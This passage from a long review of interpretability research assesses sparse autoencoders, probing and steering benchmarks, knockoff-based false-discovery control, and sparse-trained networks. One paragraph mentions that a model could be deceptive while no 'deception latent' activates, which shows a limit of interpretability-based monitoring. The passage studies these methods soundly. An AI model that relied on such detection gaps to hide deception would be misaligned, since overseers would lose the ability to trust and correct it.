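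The test then measures how well an SAE can make the same edits by changing only a few latents. For each sentence, an algorithm chooses which latents to remove from the original activations and which to add from the target sentence's activations, trying to bring the vector as close as possible to the target. The latents do not have to match the three attributes, so a dictionary that divides the information differently can still succeed.

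With two to six changes, SAEs trained on such sentences could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that GPT-2 should output. They did much better than SAEs trained on the same sentences with frozen random decoders, so this test does distinguish learned directions from random ones.

But SAEs trained on general web text, as most are, did only about as well as those with frozen decoders, and often needed 32 or more changes to have a clear effect. The comparison is not quite fair, because the SAEs with frozen decoders were trained on the task's own sentences. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs extensively, either. Still, the result shows that an SAE can contain interpretable latents for a task without giving precise control over it.

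Makelov and colleagues also found that SAEs can miss a feature that the network uses. One part of the circuit represents both names, and removing either one changes the output by about the same amount. SAEs learned many latents for the name that the model should output but few for the repeated name, whose directions were slightly shorter. When the researchers shortened the longer directions, the SAEs learned more latents for the repeated name. This makes sense because the SAE loss rewards reconstruction, and longer directions contribute more to reconstruction whether or not they matter more to the output.

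### Probing against simpler methods

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tests whether SAEs help with a practical task, training classifiers on a language model's activations. Its 113 datasets include questions such as whether a headline was on the front page and whether one sentence implies another. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B and public SAEs with up to a million latents.

For each dataset, the researchers chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this classifier with five methods that use the activation vectors directly, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

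With so many methods and SAEs, an SAE classifier might get the best test score by luck. To avoid this, the researchers chose the method with the best validation score, as someone without access to the test data would, and recorded only that method's test score. They did this with and without the SAE classifiers among the options. If SAEs are useful, including them should raise the recorded score.

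With up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE classifier scored best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE classifiers to the available methods slightly lowered the average test score. This can happen when a method scores best on validation data partly by luck and then does worse on the test.

Including SAEs did not raise the average score even when training data were scarce or imbalanced, where they had a better chance of helping because meaningful latents might make it easier to learn from few examples. The researchers tried training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples and class balances from 5% to 95%, and in some of these settings an SAE classifier was selected on up to 40 datasets. They also randomly changed up to half of the training labels. Validation scores are unreliable in that case, so they compared one SAE classifier directly with logistic regression, and the SAE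 classifier did worse.

This is strong evidence against using these SAEs to detect a concept when labelled examples exist, but weaker evidence about whether individual latents match the network's features. A dictionary could contain many correct latents but lack the ones needed for a given dataset, while a classifier trained on the activation vectors can learn whatever direction fits the labels.

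### Steering, and Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Chanin cites *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, for the finding that steering with an SAE does worse than two alternatives. One is to ask the model for the concept in the prompt. The other is to steer with the difference in means, which is the average activation vector on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

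Chanin adds that Google DeepMind's interpretability team found similar problems on a probing task relevant to safety. The team announced in the title of its 2025 report that it had "negative results" on practical tasks and was giving SAE research lower priority. Google DeepMind did not abandon SAEs, though, and that year it also published a technical paper on Gemma Scope 2, a second public collection of interpretability tools for its models.

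Probes and both steering alternatives start with a named concept, so the comparisons provide little evidence about what an SAE might find when nobody knows what to look for.

### Where latents have helped

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists several successes by other researchers. Marks and colleagues used latents to find and remove bias in a classifier. Karvonen and colleagues found that, with few labelled examples, latents worked better than other methods for stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. Smith and Brinkmann found undesirable features in a preference model, which scores text by how much people would like it. Each is a detailed study of one case, and the comparisons with simpler methods vary in rigour.

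As the last case shows, the main advantage of an SAE is that it needs no list of concepts in advance. Bricken and colleagues' unexpected base64 latent is another example. Makelov and colleagues report that latents suggested several details of the name-completion circuit that earlier work had not described.

Simpler methods can be competitive even at finding accidental patterns and poor-quality labels in datasets, where latents had seemed promising. The probing study got similar results without an SAE. Reproducing a known discovery is easier than making it, though, so a fair comparison would hide the pattern from the people using each method. We also need to know how many interesting latents turn out to be misleading, because we can't judge the method's reliability from a few successes chosen from thousands of latents.

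### Which benchmarks are reliable

Developers of new SAE designs usually rely on standard scores instead of individual discoveries. Chanin checked six of the scores in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. Two of them measure the effect of removing latents:

- *Spurious correlation removal (SCR)* trains a classifier on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are men. It then removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
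- *Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)* trains a classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions. It removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more this harms that classifier than the others.

Chanin first ran each test five times on the same public SAE, changing only the test's random seed. The table gives the smallest difference between two single runs that would be statistically reliable:

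| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with 5 latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Probing with 1 latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Written descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin next ran a check on simulated data from *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known. He scored 35 trained SAEs and a perfect dictionary, which held the 4,096 most common true directions and gave their exact strengths. He also made broken dictionaries by replacing an SAE's weights with random numbers or by shuffling its decoder so that latents wrote one another's directions.

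SCR failed this check. At its standard setting, it ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. When the test removed 500 latents instead of 10, SCR tended to give lower scores to SAEs that had recovered the true directions better (a correlation of −0.64). At its standard setting, TPP had almost no correlation with direction recovery (−0.03). On Gemma 2 2B, both scores fell during training when the test removed 500 latents, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. Chanin recommends against using either metric.

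Probing tracked direction recovery much better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that the SAEs could represent at least in part. The version with 113 datasets, adapted from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, was the most reliable test overall. But probing stops distinguishing between SAEs long before they are perfect. Probes using 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy in almost every trained SAE, even though the average similarity between the SAE's latents and the true directions was only 0.56 to 0.79.

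Probing scores also depend only on when latents are active. Shuffling the decoder doesn't change that, so an SAE whose latents write the wrong directions would get the same score. The correlation between probing scores and direction recovery probably arises because SAEs with better encoders usually have better decoders too.

The last check compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs, each trained from three random seeds. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the four designs. Four of these measured reconstruction, and the other three were the editing score and two scores for probing on 113 datasets, one using a single latent and the other using five. For nine other scores, each of the three seeds favoured a different design. A small improvement reported on one of these scores from a single training run may be due to chance.

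### Limiting false discoveries with knockoffs

Chance also affects searches for task-related latents in a dictionary. If researchers test 32,768 latents and accept a 5% chance of a false positive on each, about 1,600 will pass even if none is related to the task. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this problem with model-X knockoffs, a statistical method developed by Candès and colleagues.

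A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent. It has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does, but the researcher generates it without looking at the labels, so it has no link to the task beyond what the real latents already provide. The method has four steps:

1. Generate one knockoff for every latent.
2. Train a single classifier on the real latents and the knockoffs together.
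3. For each latent, calculate W, the size of the classifier's weight on the real latent minus the size of its weight on the knockoff.
4. Choose a threshold t and keep the latents for which W is at least t.

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, the classifier cannot tell it from its knockoff, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless ones have W at or above t by chance. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below 10%, the method uses the smallest t for which

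(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active latents in an SAE for Pythia 70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The method kept 129 latents. The formula implies that at most 11 knockoffs outscored their real latents by the same margin.

The guarantee holds only if the knockoffs follow the latents' true distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian distribution with matching correlations. But a sparse latent is exactly zero on many inputs, while a Gaussian knockoff almost never is, so the classifier might treat the two differently even when the latent is useless. So the real rate of false discoveries could be above or below 10%. The knockoffs are also random, and the experiment used only one seed.

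Enkhbayar's conclusion that about 75% of the latents carry no signal about sentiment does not follow, because the method limits false discoveries, not missed ones. If two latents respond to nearly the same inputs, neither adds much once the classifier has the other, so the method may select neither. Feature splitting could make this common.

A latent that passes helps predict the label, but the network may not use it. An ablation with random controls could then test whether it does. Leaving the ablation until second makes sense because testing the effects of 129 latents takes far less work than testing thousands.

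### Whether usefulness is enough

On the pragmatic view, latents need not be the network's true units as long as they help people predict, control or investigate the network. Leask and colleagues' advice to choose a dictionary's width to suit the task fits this view. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* makes the related argument that a method which really improves our understanding of networks should also improve performance on some practical task where success is hard to fake. Practical tests have the advantage that we can score them without knowing the true features.

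However, usefulness is an imperfect test of whether a dictionary describes a network correctly. Makelov and colleagues point out that latents might give good control over a network even if people cannot interpret them. A dictionary could also describe the network correctly and still perform worse than a probe trained on labelled data for one concept. The negative probing results are therefore evidence against using SAEs for probing more than against the idea that networks have sparse features.

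The opposing view is that an explanation of a network must refer to units the network uses, because otherwise we can't expect it to hold in new situations. Lee and colleagues' results support part of this. Seventeen latents seemed useful when the only test was log-probability, but only one had a specific effect. Of the three latents checked for side effects, it was also the only one that left the model's other abilities intact. Even someone who cares only about results therefore has good reason to ask whether an intervention acts on the right part of the network. Answering that takes evidence that a particular latent has the claimed effect, but not a complete list of true features.

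How accurate a dictionary must be depends on the claim it is used to support. If a latent suggests that a model has learned something undesirable, researchers can check by other means, and a wrong lead only wastes time. An imperfect dictionary can therefore be a good search tool. It is much harder to justify concluding that a model is not being deceptive because no deception latent is active. The dictionary may lack such a latent, or absorption may have kept the latent from activating in the case that matters. To support that conclusion, researchers would need evidence that the dictionary has recovered the relevant features and detects them reliably, not just that it was useful on past examples.

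## Networks trained to be sparse

An SAE describes a finished network, so its latents may not match the network's features. Researchers can avoid this problem by training the network itself to be sparse and then interpreting its own units and connections, although these may still mean nothing to people. But sparsity can make the network worse at its task, whereas fitting an SAE leaves the network unchanged.

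### Competing units with an IBP gate

Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2019), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Deep Networks with Local Competition*, replaced the neurons of small image classifiers with blocks of competing units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, but only one unit per block passes its result on, and the others output zero. During training, the winner is random, with better odds for larger sums. In a block of two units with sums h₁ and h₂, the first wins with probability

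exp(h₁) / (exp(h₁) + exp(h₂)).

Sums of 2 and 1 give the first unit a 73% chance. After training, the unit with the larger sum always wins.

Competition within blocks determines how many units are active on each image, which is half of them when blocks have two units. A set of on/off variables with an Indian buffet process (IBP) prior determines how many components the network has. In convolutional layers, which slide small pattern detectors across an image, each variable turns a whole block on or off. In ordinary layers, each variable turns on or off the connection from one input to a block. These variables are the same for every image, so a component is available for all images or for none.

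Panousis and colleagues used the stick-breaking form of the IBP with α = 1, so the average prior probability halves with each successive block and is below 1% from the seventh onwards. After training, they removed every component whose estimated probability of being on was below 0.01. With two units per block, the results were:

| Task | Size of ordinary network | Size after removal | Error of ordinary network | Error after removal |
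|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ordinary layers | about 266,000 weights | 19,170 weights | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 20 and 50 detectors | 6 and 6 detectors | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Small colour photographs, convolutional | 64 and 64 detectors | 40 and 42 detectors | 17.0% | 17.5% |

In the first network, the gates rather than the competition produced most of the reduction. With the same gates but ordinary ReLU units, the network kept 20,938 weights and had an error of 1.75%, a difference of about five images in the 10,000-image test set. Competition helped more in the convolutional network for digits, where the ReLU version kept 10 and 16 detectors at the same error.

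Cheng and colleagues present sparsity priors as a way to combat overfitting, but removing components did not improve accuracy in the networks that Panousis and colleagues trained. With all its connections, the first network had an error of 1.31%, or 1.47% with its weights stored at low precision. The training used a mean-field approximation, which can switch off useful units, so the number of remaining components is not a reliable estimate of how many the task needs.

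A network's small size is not evidence that its units are interpretable, because a network can be small when each unit represents several unrelated features, as in superposition. Training a network to be sparse also does not reward units that people can describe.

Panousis and colleagues examined which units won for each digit. For any two digits, the same unit usually won in fewer than half of the blocks, and they took this as evidence that the competition encodes useful distinctions. But with two units per block, choosing a winner for each digit at random would give an average overlap of 50%, and with ten digits, no choice of winners could bring the average below 44%. An overlap just under 50% is therefore very weak evidence of specialisation.

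### Describing the competing units

In *DISCOVER*, Panousis and Chatzis (2023) went on to study what competing units represent. They trained larger image classifiers with 2 to 24 units per block, keeping the competition but not the IBP gates. Accuracy fell slowly as the networks became sparser. DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, scored 72.2% with ordinary units, 72.5% with two units per block, and 70.5% with 24, when only about 4% of the competing units were active on each image.

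They described each unit using CLIP, which scores how well a piece of text fits an image. They recorded the unit's activations on a large set of images, then chose the word or phrase whose CLIP scores on those images followed the most similar pattern.

Panousis and Chatzis tested the descriptions by measuring the cosine similarity between their text embeddings and those of the image class names. In one comparison, with the 20,000 most common English words as possible descriptions, the similarity was 0.613 for the ordinary DeiT-Tiny and 0.646 for the version with 16 competing units per block. Versions with competing units scored higher in nearly all the comparisons, but usually by a small margin. A description can also be accurate without resembling a class name, as "white fur" would be for a unit that responds to many animals with white fur.

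A stricter test measured how often a unit received exactly the right class name. The average was 78.0% for the ordinary DeiT-Tiny, 78.05% with eight units per block and 78.3% with 16. On one image set, the paper highlights a gain of about ten percentage points for a transformer with competing units over an ordinary convolutional network. Most of that gain came from using a transformer, since the ordinary DeiT-Tiny scored 53.0% on the same images and the version with eight units per block scored 53.1%. The test also applies only to the final classification layer, where training assigns each unit a class, so it provides little evidence about the competing units in earlier layers.

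Competition leaves fewer active units to inspect. For one image, 757 of 768 units in a layer of the ordinary network had non-zero outputs, compared with 48 in the version with 16 units per block. These counts exaggerate the difference, because the ordinary network's activation function rarely gives exactly zero and many of its non-zero outputs were small. The units' descriptions were not always convincing. For the same image, apparently of a white furry animal, the second most active unit in the version with eight units per block had the description "a cucumber plant".

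### Transformers with few connections

Limiting activity still leaves each unit connected to many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited the connections instead. They trained language models to predict Python code, and after each training step they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and tightened the limit over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. The models also had a mild limit on activity, with about a quarter of the activations non-zero at most points in the network.

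In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, who also led the work on TopK SAEs, explains that this method is attractive because it guarantees that units interact with only a few others. It also rules out interference weights, the accidental connections between unrelated features that superposition creates.

Gao and colleagues then looked for the circuit, or part of each network, that performs a simple task. They wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm learned which nodes (neurons and other individual channels) it could freeze at their average values while the rest still did the task. The target was a loss of 0.15, which means giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%.

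At the same overall prediction loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense ones. Part of this difference comes from the main measure of size, the number of non-zero connections. The algorithm removes nodes rather than individual connections, so in a dense network, 20 surviving neurons that each take input from 20 channels count as 400 connections, even if most of those connections hardly matter.

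Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One channel detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head finds the opening mark among the earlier tokens and copies its type. The four main components have 41 connections across the whole network, so they probably have other roles too.

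A second circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a list. It detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text, so a higher average indicates a nested list. Gao and colleagues used this explanation to predict that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than the size of the circuit because the researchers could use the explanation to predict a failure on new inputs.

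### Whether the circuits are the network's own

Gao and colleagues tested their circuits with two kinds of ablation. A circuit could still do its task when they froze every other node at its average activation. When they instead ablated the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance dropped severely.

These checks are useful but incomplete. Replacing nodes' values with averages is an easy test because it removes all variation from the rest of the network. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test that replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's value with its value on another input. Gao and colleagues found this test much harder to pass and acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by its standards.

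The search for a circuit is also a form of training, because for each task the algorithm tries many ways of selecting nodes and keeps what works. It could therefore assemble a circuit that solves the task differently from the full network. If ablating those nodes harms the network, the network depends on them, but they may not work together there as they do in the isolated circuit. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, replicated the main results and presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's true computations. There is some evidence for the bracket circuit, because the prediction about long lists held in the full model, but most of the 20 circuits have not been tested this way.

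### The cost of sparsity

For a given number of weights, making the network sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Gao and colleagues improved both by widening the network while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed. But they struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later review, still describes such scaling as a challenge.

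Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, which scattered non-zero weights do not form. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks but only about 60 trillion by other means. Training also calculates updates for the weights currently at zero, since any of them might become useful. Gao and colleagues expect the extra computation to fall somewhat but doubt that such models will ever match the most capable dense ones.

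"Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits" also tests whether a sparse model can help explain an existing dense one. The sparse model is trained alongside "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at each layer. Changing the sparse model's quotation-mark channel, then translating that change into the dense model, made the dense model much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect.

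Each bridge is in effect an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations. Researchers therefore have to show that the sparse model matches the dense one, which sparse training had let them avoid. Two successful edits are only preliminary evidence that it does.

Special training may also be less necessary than it seems. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that circuits in ordinary language models are as sparse when described in neurons as in SAE latents. This is consistent with the 16-fold difference, because Arora and colleagues compared two ways of describing a dense network, whereas Gao and colleagues compared dense networks with sparse ones. But it suggests that researchers should try an ordinary network's neurons before training an SAE or a sparse model.

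### Explaining individual weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights have a clear role, without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero, found the text positions where the network's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those positions. One successful rule was that the current token is "import" or "from".

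To score a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and put it back only where the rule applied. A good rule had to undo at least 75% of the harm. Putting the weight back everywhere else had to undo at most 25%, and the rule could cover no more than half of all positions. They kept the best of about 100 rules for each weight and tested it on new text. The strictest test used ten new samples and required a reliably high average:

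| Network | Passed on the original text | Passed on one new sample | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. The results also show that a description can easily overfit. Choosing the best of 100 rules made 12% of Pythia's weights look interpretable on the original text, but almost none passed the strictest test.

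The test still disadvantages dense networks, because they spread each function over many weights and a single weight usually has little effect. It therefore shows that individual weights are more meaningful units in sparse networks, but not how much easier the whole network is to understand. Most non-zero weights in the sparse networks also failed the test. Some may have roles that the rules cannot express, because the rules mostly checked one token or its neighbours. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four networks stayed the same.

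One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responded mainly to numbers. Each of its nine non-zero input weights had its own rule, and some of these rules were more detailed than the neuron's overall response, distinguishing numbers with one, two or three digits.

### Random controls, seeds and memorisation

Both lines of work compared sparse networks with ordinary trained ones, but the main experiments did not include untrained networks with the same sparsity. The omission matters because Heap and colleagues found that SAEs on untrained language models have many latents that respond to a single token, and single-token rules were also the most common kind for individual weights. Competing units with random weights might also have different winners for different digits simply because the digits look different.

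There is also little evidence on whether the same concepts or circuits recur across random seeds. *DISCOVER* reports the spread of its accuracy scores, but not how often the same concepts return in another run. Gao and colleagues compared seeds only to see which tokens different models predict poorly. They also noticed that a second sparse model, trained with bridges, had a quotation-mark circuit similar to the first model's. This is encouraging, but it is a single informal comparison. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) is more systematic, training small models from three seeds at each sparsity level. Its title indicates that agreement between circuits depends on how researchers extract and compare them.

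None of the main experiments directly tested whether individual units or weights memorise training items. The image classifiers did well on new images, so they cannot have relied mainly on memorisation, but a few units could still store particular training images. Gao and colleagues moved one simple kind of memorisation out of the sparse network by adding a dense table of which token tends to follow which.

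Their models probably had little room to memorise individual files. If Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter applies, a model with 10 million non-zero weights can store 36 million bits, or about 0.001 bits for each of the 35 billion tokens in the dataset. When one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, the positions of the non-zero weights can store at most about 11 more bits per non-zero weight, which raises the total to only about 0.004 bits per token.

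The strictest test of individual weights adds some indirect evidence. A weight that only helped reproduce one passage would be unlikely to pass, because it would have almost no effect on ten samples without that passage. It could still pass if the passage recurs in many files, as licences do.
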